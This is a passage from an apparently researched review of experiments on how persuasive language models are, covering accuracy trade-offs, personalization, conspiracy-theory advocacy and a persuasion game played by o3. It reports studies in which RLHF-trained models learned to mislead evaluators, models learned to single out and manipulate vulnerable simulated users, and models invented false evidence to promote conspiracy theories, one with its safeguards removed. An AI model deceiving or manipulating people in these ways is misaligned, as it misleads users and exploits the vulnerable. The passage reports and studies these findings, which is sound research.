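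| Personalization | 0.4 |

The headline percentages are harder to compare than these percentage-point gains. The 51 percent comes from the most favourable case, a small model with a low starting effect, while the 27 percent is an average over all the models. The percentage gain from scale depends on how much compute a developer adds. A tenfold increase in compute at the frontier would add 1.59 points to a base of 10.6, or about 15 percent.

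### More persuasion, less accuracy

The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81 percent of the models' claims did. The changes that made models more persuasive usually lowered that share. Under the information instruction, it fell from 78 to 62 percent for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o and from 73 to 45 percent for xAI's Grok-3. The reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. OpenAI's revision of GPT-4o, which brought the largest persuasion gain from post-training, came with a drop of 12.5 points. Imitation training raised accuracy by 4.9 points with no clear gain in persuasion.

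Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also looked for the most persuasive combination of model, training, instruction and personalization. They used a statistical model to predict which conversations would be most persuasive, then measured the effect in the top 500. It averaged 15.9 points overall and 26.1 points among people who were initially opposed. These conversations contained an average of 22.5 checkable claims, 30 percent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 percent in the average condition.

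The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. In one version of the experiment, the researchers explicitly told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information. Its claims became slightly less accurate, and its persuasive effect fell by 0.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Conversations with a larger number of inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The inaccuracies probably arose because a model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes runs out of good ones.

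Among the ten models with identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. But when developers or researchers pushed a given model to persuade harder, it became more persuasive and less accurate.

### Learning from people's reactions

The reward model learned from a record of what had changed people's minds, which books don't provide in that form. Ordinary post-training can also accidentally teach a model what persuades people, because human raters can approve of answers that only seem right.

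In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions and write programs. With an imperfect reward, the models learned to exploit evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them even when the answer was wrong. To test whether the reward was responsible, they repeated the training with a perfect one, given only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, training no longer rewarded better explanations, so evaluators often found the explanations unconvincing and marked themselves unsure.

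That comparison isolates the effect of the reward, which the scale results cannot do. The training method and the tasks stayed the same, but when the reward changed, the models lost much of their ability to convince. Knowing the answer therefore does not automatically make a model good at arguing for it.

In the same year, Williams and colleagues studied feedback from users instead of paid raters in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained models on approval from simulated users, some of whom would reward manipulative answers. The models learned to manipulate. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving normally with everyone else. Pretraining presumably helped them recognise the signs of a vulnerable person, but the feedback rewarded them for manipulating such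 people. Real people might respond differently from simulated ones, so the experiment shows that this kind of learning is possible but not how often it happens in products.

### Learning from descriptions

Text can change what a model does as well as what it knows. In *Taken Out of Context*, a 2023 study, Berglund and colleagues trained models on written descriptions of invented chatbots, one of which always replied in German. The training included no examples of that chatbot's replies, but the model could still answer in German when later asked to respond as that chatbot. This worked only when the training text described the chatbot in many different wordings, and larger models did better.

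In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories in which AI systems behave well. Both kinds of text reduced misbehaviour in tests. Training the models directly on situations like those in one of the tests improved their scores on that test, but not in separate audits.

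Although neither study measured persuasion, they make it more plausible that a model could learn a manipulator's habits from the many accounts of manipulation in its pretraining text, without practising on anyone. But that text describes both honest persuaders and swindlers, and we cannot predict from these experiments which a model will imitate when someone asks it to win an argument.

### How much of the skill comes from text

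A reasonable hypothesis is that pretraining supplies the material for persuasion, and later training and instructions bring it out. The best evidence comes from the largest Llama model, which after pretraining was trained only on the 100,000 ordinary conversations, with no training in persuasion and no reward for winning approval. It moved people by 8.7 points, compared with 8.4 in the same study for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had all of OpenAI's post-training. Learning from human approval can make a model more convincing, but a model can evidently match a leading commercial system of 2024 without it.

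The weakest models also support the hypothesis. The smallest Qwen model received the same post-training and instructions, but its effect of 1.2 points was not clearly different from zero. Instructions do little for a model that cannot carry them out. The finding that post-training matters more than scale concerns the next improvement to models that are already very large. Pretraining made a difference of 7.5 points between the smallest and largest of the ten models, more than any reward model or instruction added.

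The phrase "absorbed from text" leaves out the size of the model, which contributes to training compute along with the amount of text. The three smallest Qwen models were trained on equal amounts of text, and their persuasive effects rose with size from 1.2 to 3.1 points. The smallest Llama model was trained on nearly four times as much text as a Qwen model of about the same size, but was no more persuasive. This second comparison is rough because the two companies used different text. Still, a model's capacity to learn from text seems to have mattered at least as much as the amount of text.

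What the larger models had learned need not have been social knowledge. Only 40 percent of the smallest Qwen model's claims passed as accurate, against 74 percent for the largest Llama model, so the Qwen model may have failed because it lacked facts or fluent English, not because it understood people especially poorly. The strategy results also suggest this, since instructions that relied on psychological technique either didn't help or did harm, while the one that relied on knowledge of the policy worked best. Much of what these models learned from text may have been facts about subjects like rail fares and carbon taxes, and how to arrange those facts into an argument.

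The reward model's success also suggests a gap in the Llama models' social knowledge. If they could have predicted which of their 12 candidate replies would persuade a particular person most, they could have chosen it without the reward model, which learned to choose better from tens of thousands of recorded human reactions. Text therefore seems to have supplied most of the ability to write a persuasive reply, but less of the ability to judge which reply to send.

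A cleaner test would train models of the same size on datasets that differ only in how much argument, advice and salesmanship they contain. If the models trained without such writing persuaded just as well, general knowledge and fluency would better explain the skill.

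## Why the amount of information matters

The champion debaters who lost to the AI also argued from facts, after about eight hours of research each, so the use of evidence alone cannot explain the AI's lead. The AI might have argued more skilfully, by choosing better facts or fitting them more closely to the listener, or it might just have said more. In the first study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second.

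The researchers ran a second study to separate the effect of skill from the effect of the amount written. They coached debaters on the AI's methods and made the AI write at a debater's pace.

### Coaching the debaters

Forty-three of the 56 debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also reread their own conversations, marked with how much each listener's opinion had changed, and see what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Then they argued the same issues again for the same prizes.

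After coaching, the debaters' messages were about ten words longer, and they made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, a 54 percent increase. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the gain could be due to chance.

Extra facts may still help a human persuader despite this result. The debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54 percent increase, which implies that they went from about three claims to four and a half. They had moved towards the AI's method but were still making very few claims. In the *Levers* experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. That would predict a gain of about half a point here, which is too small for a study of this size to detect.

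### Slowing the AI down

In the other half of the study, Hackenburg and colleagues delayed the AI's replies by an average of about 92 seconds and aimed for an average length of 51 words. Because models follow word limits only loosely, the researchers adjusted each model's target daily. The next day's target was (E − pM) / (1 − p), where E is the desired average, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of conversations already collected. For example, a model that had averaged 60 words over the first 40 percent of its conversations would get a new target of (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words.

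| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind the unconstrained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

At human speed and length, the AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

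Even when slowed, the AI moved people by 9.7 points, about as much as the coached debaters did and twice as much as the random laypeople. Its greater output therefore explains its lead over the debaters, but not how it came to match them per word.

The restriction changed length and delay at the same time, so the study cannot show which mattered more. The result also depends on the debaters having typed, at about 34 words a minute. People ordinarily speak at around 150, so a human persuader would have a much smaller disadvantage in a spoken conversation.

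Listeners' ratings suggest that slowing the AI mainly reduced the information it conveyed. On scales from 0 to 100, their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by 11.8 points. Their ratings of how understood they felt fell by 6.8 points, and enjoyment fell by 6.4. They rated the slowed AI 7.5 points higher on how human it seemed.

### Counting the claims

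Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words mattered because of the claims they contained. By an automated count like the one in the *Levers* study, the unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed AI about 12. The researchers then fitted a line relating the average number of claims to the persuasive effect across 13 groups of persuaders, some human and some AI. They put claims on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling in number corresponds to the same change in the predicted effect. The fit had an R² of 0.89.

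R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a fitted line accounts for. Suppose four groups have persuasive effects of 6, 6, 10 and 14 points, an average of 9. The squared distances from that average add up to 44. If the line predicts 5, 7, 11 and 13, it misses each group by one point, and the squared misses add up to 4. The line accounts for 40 of the 44, so R² is about 0.91. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, so an R² of 0.89 for group averages does not mean that claims explain 89 percent of why one listener was persuaded and another was not.

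The same pattern held among the human groups alone (0.89) and among the AI groups alone (0.90), so it does not simply reflect some other difference between people and machines. When Hackenburg and colleagues included the numbers of words and claims in the same equation, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words. Emphatic wording did not explain the AI's lead, since the AI used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders.

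The slowed AI fits the theory less well. It made about 12 claims per conversation, more than twice as many as the coached debaters, but was only as persuasive. Each of the debaters' claims may have been more persuasive than each of the AI's. An analysis that adjusts for the number of claims weakly supports this when it includes the slowed AI, with human persuaders 1.4 points ahead of an AI that made as many claims (interval −0.1 to 3.0). Without the slowed AI, they were 0.9 points behind (−3.0 to 1.1). Both differences could be due to chance.

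Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade more, but their data cannot distinguish between them. Each claim may strengthen the case a little. A longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing them. If persuasion depends on finding the one argument that matters to a listener, making many claims is a substitute for understanding that listener, and a persuader who knew them well would not need to do it. If people respond to the number itself, padding should work about as well as evidence.

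Counting only accurate claims lowered R² from 0.89 to 0.75, which suggests that inaccurate claims also persuaded people. Listeners barely noticed the inaccuracies, as the correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the partner had "lied or made things up" was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

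### Arguing for conspiracy theories

If listeners cannot tell true claims from false ones, a model should be able to argue people into a falsehood about as easily as out of one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated their belief again. Fact-checking software classed 91 percent of the theories as false.

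Three of the experiments used GPT-4o. The first used a version whose safeguards had been nearly all removed by extra training. The second used the standard version, and the third used the standard version with instructions to make only accurate and truthful arguments.

| GPT-4o version | People | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims, for / against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
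| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% / 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% / 4.0% |

Without the accuracy instruction, the model was about as persuasive when it argued for a theory as when it argued against one. Participants even rated the AI that argued for the theory as more informative and less adversarial, perhaps because they had picked theories they already half believed. In the first experiment, large shifts toward the truth were more common than large shifts away from it, which the averages don't show. Of those who heard the case against a theory, 16 percent moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for one. When a second conversation immediately rebutted the false claims, belief fell below its starting point.

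The accuracy instruction cut the effect of arguing for a theory by about two-thirds and left the effect of arguing against one almost unchanged. In 15 percent of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't. Often it started by setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14 points. These conversations explain only part of the reduced effect, because even when the model did promote the theory, it had 64 percent of the standard version's effect.

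That weaker effect shows that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. The model made about as many substantive claims per conversation with the accuracy instruction (12.0) as without it (12.6), but it persuaded fewer people of the theories, probably because a false theory has few true facts in its favour and an honest advocate soon runs out of useful ones. Accuracy does not fully protect people, because a model can still mislead them by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. Most of the claims made for the theories were accurate in all three experiments, and in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points.

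The fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, and 41 percent of its claims were false. Grok 4 raised belief by 20.9 points with 82 percent false claims, and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1 points with 89 percent. The most persuasive of these three models therefore had the smallest share of false claims, but three models are too few to establish a pattern. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

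Participants in that experiment also drafted a social media post about the theory and said how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against a theory, the share of people willing to publish a supportive post fell by 23.9 percentage points. When the researchers told the AI to argue for one, the share fell by 20.8 points with GPT-5.2, which seldom complied, and rose by less than nine points with each of the other three models. None of those increases was statistically significant. People who came to believe a conspiracy theory after an AI argued for it were apparently still cautious about endorsing it in public.

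### Why people argue back less

The outcome also depends on how much listeners resist. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on this that Tomaino and S. Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but in both cases a language model wrote the replies and argued against the participant's initial view. Any difference in the results therefore came from what participants believed about their partner.

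Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. They expressed less disagreement, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino's explanation is that people see an AI's position as fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it. Arguing back normally makes people think of reasons for the view they already hold, and people who do not argue lack that defence against persuasion.

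Three variations support this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could change its mind, and again when they gave participants the goal of persuading it. The AI also lost its advantage when participants read a message they could not answer.

Resistance may also partly explain what happened when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down. The researchers did not tell listeners what they were talking to, but an instant 294-word reply strongly suggests an AI, and the slowed AI seemed more human. Some listeners may have taken it for a person and argued back more, which would have weakened its effect for a reason unrelated to information. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, more simply, that long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to evaluate the claims and object to them.

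Other evidence on the effect of believing that one's partner is an AI is mixed. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports a study in which the AI's effect on belief did not depend on whether people thought it was a machine or a person. According to Stanford (2025), Tormala and Lu found that people were more receptive to an opposing message if they believed it came from an AI, which they considered better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. Those are reasons to trust an AI, whereas Tomaino's participants seem to have thought it pointless to argue with one.

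### Knowledge of the subject and knowledge of people

The knowledge that visibly persuades people in these conversations is knowledge of the subject, delivered quickly. Stafford similarly concludes in *Language models are persuasive* that backing up claims with facts matters more than the persuasive tricks psychologists have studied. The 2024 election experiment by Lin and colleagues also supports this, since its models were less persuasive when they did not use evidence, according to Scientific American.

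This changes what a model needs to have learned from text to influence people. It can out-argue a debater on rail policy by making more claims about the subject, without understanding people any better than the debater does. Text contains plenty of knowledge about such subjects, but that knowledge should matter less when the listener already has it. The AI's lead over human persuaders was modestly larger among listeners who knew relatively little about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points).

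Persuading people with information can be dishonest. A model that invents evidence for a conspiracy theory manipulates the listener by deceiving them. But the deception consists of claims about the topic, and it requires no special insight into the listener's fears or weaknesses.

More facts also do not always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided about a donation after talking to an AI adviser, a human adviser or no one. The AI advisers shared more facts than the human ones, and participants found them more convincing, but donation decisions did not differ between the groups. This is a weaker test than a contest between persuaders, because an adviser is not necessarily pushing for a particular answer.

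The experiments also don't show how well other kinds of manipulation would work. In the studies that measured opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues told every model to persuade by supplying information, so the AI's conversations were bound to be full of claims. The human persuaders could choose their own methods. They reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or careful listening than on facts in 71 percent of their conversations, and these were no more persuasive than the others. But none of those methods is manipulative in itself. A typed conversation of about 14 minutes with a stranger also gives a persuader little time to build the trust or emotional dependence that some manipulators exploit.

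## What the AI knows and finds out about its listener

Knowing the listener might help a persuader as much as knowing the subject. A shopkeeper and a student may both be open to a higher minimum wage, but for different reasons, and a persuader who knows the listener can start with the reason that fits. A language model can learn about its listener from a profile in its instructions, or by asking. Experiments with profiles have found small and unreliable gains. In the most controlled test of asking, a leading model of 2025 did no better than chance.

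### Debating with a profile of the opponent

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 Americans debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly chosen side against either another participant or GPT-4. They had four minutes for an opening and three each for a rebuttal and a conclusion. In half of the conditions, the opponent also received a short profile of the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use the profile to make arguments likely to persuade that person. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

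Compared with a debate between two people without profiles, debating GPT-4 with a profile raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2 percent (95 percent interval 26.0 to 160.7). Without a profile, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9 percent, and a human opponent with a profile lowered them by 15.7 percent, but both differences could be due to chance.

An 81 percent increase in odds is a smaller change than it sounds. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 40 percent chance gives odds of 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 1.812 gives 1.21. Turning that back into a probability, 1.21 / (1 + 1.21), gives 55 percent. So if 40 percent of participants ended up agreeing with their opponent's side after debating a person, about 55 percent would do so after debating GPT-4 with a profile. The size of the increase depends on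 the starting point:

| Agree with opponent after debating a person | Odds | Odds × 1.812 | Agree after debating GPT-4 with a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 17% |
| 40% | 0.67 | 1.21 | 55% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.81 | 64% |
| 80% | 4.00 | 7.25 | 88% |

The study's other well-known figure, 64.4 percent, is the same result in another form (1.812 / 2.812). It compares two participants with the same starting opinion, one who debated GPT-4 with a profile and one who debated a person without one. The two will often give the same final rating on a five-point scale, but when their ratings differ, the one who debated GPT-4 agrees more with the opponent 64.4 percent of the time. If 40 out of 100 such pairs tied, the participant who debated GPT-4 would agree more in about 39 pairs and less in about 21.

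Summaries often leave out the ties. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?* reported that GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64 percent of the time. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) described GPT-4 as out-persuading a human in "roughly two-thirds of trials", although the two never competed for the same listener. The 81.7 percent figure comes from the team's earlier working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), which had 820 participants.

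In a simpler analysis, Salvi and colleagues put GPT-4's advantage with a profile at 0.36 points on the five-point scale, or 9 percent of the scale's range. Some of that advantage arose because participants in the other three conditions tended to finish the debate more convinced of the side they had argued, which did not happen when GPT-4 had a profile.

All these figures compare GPT-4 with a profile to a person without one, so they cannot separate the effect of the profile from the effect of the model. The profile's effect can be measured only by comparing GPT-4 with a profile to GPT-4 without one. The original article reported a significant difference between them (P = 0.04) and concluded that personalization worked. In September 2026, an *Author Correction* (2026) by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported a calculation error. The corrected estimate is still sizeable, a 48.7 percent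 increase in the odds, but the interval runs from −2.9 to 127.6 percent and P is 0.07. With 50 debates in each of 12 conditions, the study was too small to establish whether the profile helped.

It is also unclear what GPT-4 did with the profiles. By Salvi and colleagues' measures, its writing style was nearly the same with and without them. The researchers suspect that it raised different issues with different people, but they did not test this directly.

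### When tailoring helps and when it hurts

Tailoring can help only if different arguments work best on different people. Suppose one argument moves young listeners by 8 points and older ones by 4, while another moves the young by 4 and the old by 6. If the groups are the same size, giving everyone the first argument produces an average shift of 6 points. Giving each group its better argument produces 7, and giving each its worse argument produces 4. A study that compared correct tailoring with mistaken tailoring would report a benefit of 3 points, but 2 of those points would be there only because mistaken tailoring does worse than giving everyone the first argument.

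*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) also found that messages GPT-4 fitted to their readers were not significantly more persuasive than its best general message. Some participants read a message of about 200 words fitted to up to nine of their own attributes. Others read one fitted to the wrong attributes, or the general message. The general message moved people by 6.20 points, the correctly fitted one by 4.83 and the wrongly fitted one by 3.12. Only the difference between the general message and the wrongly fitted one was statistically significant. Fitting a message to more attributes did not reliably make it more persuasive.

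They offer three explanations. The best case for a policy may depend on the policy rather than the listener. GPT-4 may have had a wrong idea of what particular groups believe. Or training on human ratings may have left it with one typical opinion for each group, so that its messages read like stereotypes. If the first explanation is right, a model could learn a great deal about people from text and be no more persuasive for it. In the other two, the model's knowledge is faulty, and a better model might make good use of the same profile. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) stressed that they had tested one model and one way of prompting it, and expected other experiments to find advantages.

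Some studies have found that messages persuade better when they match the listener's psychological profile. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* tested 33 effects of messages that ChatGPT had matched in this way. Thirty went in the expected direction and 20 were significant. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found small but consistent gains from political adverts matched to personality. It estimated that matching would persuade an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000. That estimate compares a perfect match with a typical mismatch, so it probably overstates the gain over a good general advert.

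Conversation has not made tailoring reliably better. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with GPT-4, one on immigration (1,862 people) and one on teachers' political views in the classroom (1,819 people). Participants received a general message, a message tailored to them, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn "motivational interview", in which GPT-4 offered no new arguments and instead drew out the participant's own reasons for changing position. All four methods changed attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. Neither the tailored message nor the conversations clearly beat the general message, although the experiments were large enough to detect differences of two points. The interview result is an exception to the account in which more claims mean more persuasion, because GPT-4 did about as well when it mainly asked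 and listened as when it argued.

*Tailored Truths* (2025), a debate experiment, found that a personalized model persuaded people less than a plain one. A model that used statistics did about as well as the plain one, and a system that combined personalization with statistics did best. A profile may therefore help a persuader choose among facts, even though it is a poor substitute for them. The *Levers* study found only a small average gain from personalization, even when the model had the person's own stated reasons, which are much more informative than age or party.

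*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), by Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, reports two experiments that measured actual donations to charity. Each participant read six short appeals, written by people or by GPT-4.5, and divided a ten-cent bonus among the charities and themselves. Some posts were general, some were tailored to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were falsely personalized, so that an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. In the first study, the 658 participants gave no more to correctly personalized posts than to general ones, and false personalization reduced donations. In the second, with 642 participants, correctly personalized posts received 13.7 percent of the bonus, about a quarter of a cent more than the 11.1 percent given to general posts, while falsely personalized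 posts received 11.0 percent.

Caffier and colleagues used the same AI posts in both studies, so better tailoring by the AI cannot explain why the second study found a gain. The human writers changed from behavioural science students and graduates writing for all kinds of people in the first study to ordinary Americans writing for readers like themselves in the second. That could have made the human posts fit their readers better, although the benefit of personalization did not differ significantly between human and AI posts. In the second study, readers rated the AI's personalized posts almost as persuasive as its general ones (4.93 and 4.94 on a seven-point scale), and its falsely personalized posts lower, at 4.55.

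Results in advertising are similar. Meguellati and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write one-line phone adverts for people high in openness or neuroticism, two standard personality traits. Across 400 participants, the AI's adverts won 51.1 percent of choices against existing human ones, roughly a tie. People high in openness liked the AI advert aimed at them more than other people did, but people high in neuroticism did not. A second study used newer models, including GPT-5, to make untailored adverts based on general principles such as expert authority or popularity. Those won 59.1 percent of choices by 800 participants, which shows that an AI can beat human advertisers without knowing anything about the customer. The two studies do not show that general adverts beat tailored ones, because the second also used different models, human adverts and a different format, added AI-made pictures, and had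 one of the researchers pick the best AI version.

### A game that requires finding out

A persuader with a profile of the listener doesn't have to find out what the listener thinks. Without one, a persuader needs theory of mind, the ability to understand what people do in terms of what they believe and want. In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and someone moves it to a box. A child passes by predicting that Sally will look in the basket. But a child could also get the right answer from the rule "people look for things where they left them", without thinking about Sally's beliefs. The child also only has to watch Sally, not interact with her.

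Planning theory of mind is the ability to find out what someone knows and wants, and to use that to plan how to change what they do. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability with a game called MindGames. A persuader and a listener discuss three proposals, each of which may raise or lower three things, such as the speed of AI development, its safety and public trust in it. The persuader knows all nine of these facts and wants the listener to choose a particular proposal. The listener knows five of them and has its own likes and dislikes. The persuader may not lie but can leave facts out.

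The table shows a game based on the researchers' example; the remaining numbers are illustrative. The listener likes all three things equally, so it adds up the effects it knows about and picks the proposal with the highest total. The persuader wants it to pick A.

| Proposal | Speed | Safety | Trust | Total at first | After two facts | After all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 (unknown) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
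| B | +1 (unknown) | 0 | +1 (unknown) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | +1 | −1 (unknown) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At first the listener prefers C. If the persuader reveals that A speeds up development and that C makes it less safe, the listener switches to A. If the persuader also reveals the two good facts about B, the listener chooses B and the persuader loses. Praising A alone is not enough, because A then ties with C, and the automated listener in the first experiment keeps its original choice in a tie. The right facts also depend on the listener's tastes, since someone who disliked fast development would count A's speed against it. A persuader who starts with no information therefore has to ask what the listener knows and likes, work out which two facts would make the listener choose A, and reveal only those.

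Random talk rarely works. Two of the nine facts are needed, two can spoil the result and five make no difference. If a persuader reveals *n* facts at random, possibly with repeats, the chance of success is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first part is the chance of never revealing a spoiling fact, and the part in square brackets is the chance that both needed facts then appear. With six facts, these are 0.221 and 0.340, which multiply to 7.5 percent. No other number of facts gives a better chance.

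### o3 against a bot and against people

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used the game to test OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before answering). In the first experiment, the listener was a simple bot that answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Only facts about the proposals could change its choice. In half of the games, the persuader could see what the bot knew and liked, and in the other half it had to find out. The researchers compared o3's 200 games with 401 games played by 124 people in the 2025 study.

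The second and third experiments replaced the bot with people. In the second, the listeners had assigned likes and dislikes and earned a bonus for choosing the best proposal by those standards. In the third, they followed their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. The figures are the percentages of games in which the listener chose the persuader's proposal:

| Listener | o3, told the listener's mind | o3, not told | People, told | People, not told |
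|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 65 | 6 | 22 | 29 |
| People with assigned values | 66 | 51 | 35 | 34 |
| People with their own values | 94 | 43 | 54 | 37 |

Against the bot, o3 was three times as successful as people when it was told what was in the bot's mind, and no better than chance when it had to ask. People did about equally well either way. The arithmetic seems to have limited them, since it is tedious to do by hand but easy for o3. An earlier reasoning model, o1-preview, showed the same pattern in the 2025 study by Moore and colleagues. It won 78 percent of games when told what was in the bot's mind and was not reliably above chance when it had to ask.

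Against people, o3's weakness mostly disappeared. Its apparent lead over human persuaders when neither knew the listener's mind could be due to chance in both experiments, but it was clearly ahead when both had that information. It also achieved this while asking very little. These are the average numbers of questions about the listener's knowledge or wishes, and of facts revealed, in games where the persuader had to find out:

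| Listener | o3: questions | o3: facts | People: questions | People: facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 4.7 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| People with assigned values | 0.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| People with their own values | 0.6 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

In the bot games, o3 asked questions, though fewer than people did, and then revealed about five facts when two would have been right. A persuader who revealed five different facts chosen at random would win about 8 percent of the time, close to o3's 6 percent. But in an ordinary conversation about policy, adding another true point rarely hurts the speaker, and making more claims generally goes with more persuasion.

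### How people were persuaded anyway

Moore and colleagues calculated what the bot would have chosen given the facts that persuaders told people with assigned values. When o3 was not shown the listener's mental state, it won 51 percent of its games, but the same facts would have won over the bot in only 2 percent. For human persuaders, the figures were 34 and 2 percent. Something other than a well-planned choice of facts must have persuaded the listeners.

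Part of the explanation is that the bot kept its first choice when two proposals looked equally good, while a person could choose the one the persuader preferred without giving anything up. Being persuadable did not hurt these listeners either. Judged by their assigned values and all nine facts, they chose better than the bot would have in 19 percent of games and never chose worse.

People also help a persuader by volunteering what they value, as when a listener asks which option would do most for the environment. In practice, this made the games in which o3 had to find out about its listener more like those in which it already had that information. But these hints can't fully explain o3's success with people, because a persuader who used them to pick the right facts would have convinced the bot too. When listeners followed their own values, persuaders could also try to change those values.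 In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems, an argument that would not affect a bot with fixed values.

The researchers conclude that o3 can persuade without planning theory of mind. They suggest it relies on associations between situations and strategies, while people can also reason about how a belief or wish will cause someone to act. Human persuaders seem to do this only when they must, since they asked the bot six questions per game but asked other people fewer than two.

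Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the results could have other explanations. o3 might understand minds well enough but plan poorly over several turns, or lose track of what it has already learned. The bot never volunteers anything and gives stock replies, which a model trained mainly on cooperative human conversation may handle badly. GPT-4o, which classified messages as questions or disclosures, could also have made mistakes. To test these explanations, researchers could make the persuader finish its questions and write down what the listener knows and wants before it reveals any facts. If o3 wrote an accurate summary and still revealed too much, the problem would be its planning.

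The experiments with people were also small after exclusions. The researchers dropped games in which the listener's first choice did not fit the listener's own values, because those listeners might not have understood the task. Dropping these and unfinished games left 184 of 413 games with assigned values and 146 of 422 with real ones. Listeners made their first choice before hearing from the persuader, so the persuader could not have affected who was excluded. But the 94 percent figure comes from only 18 games, of which o3 won 17. When the researchers relaxed the exclusions, o3's advantage over people in those conditions held up, but the difference between its own results with and without knowledge of the listener's values did not.

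o3 dates from April 2025, and much stronger models have since appeared. The similar failure of o1-preview shows that the weakness survived at least one round of improvement. It does not show that it survives in the models of late 2026, and Moore and colleagues tested none of those. Their more durable finding is about the listeners: most people can be persuaded by someone who has made little effort to find out what they think.

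### Answering questions about minds and using the answers

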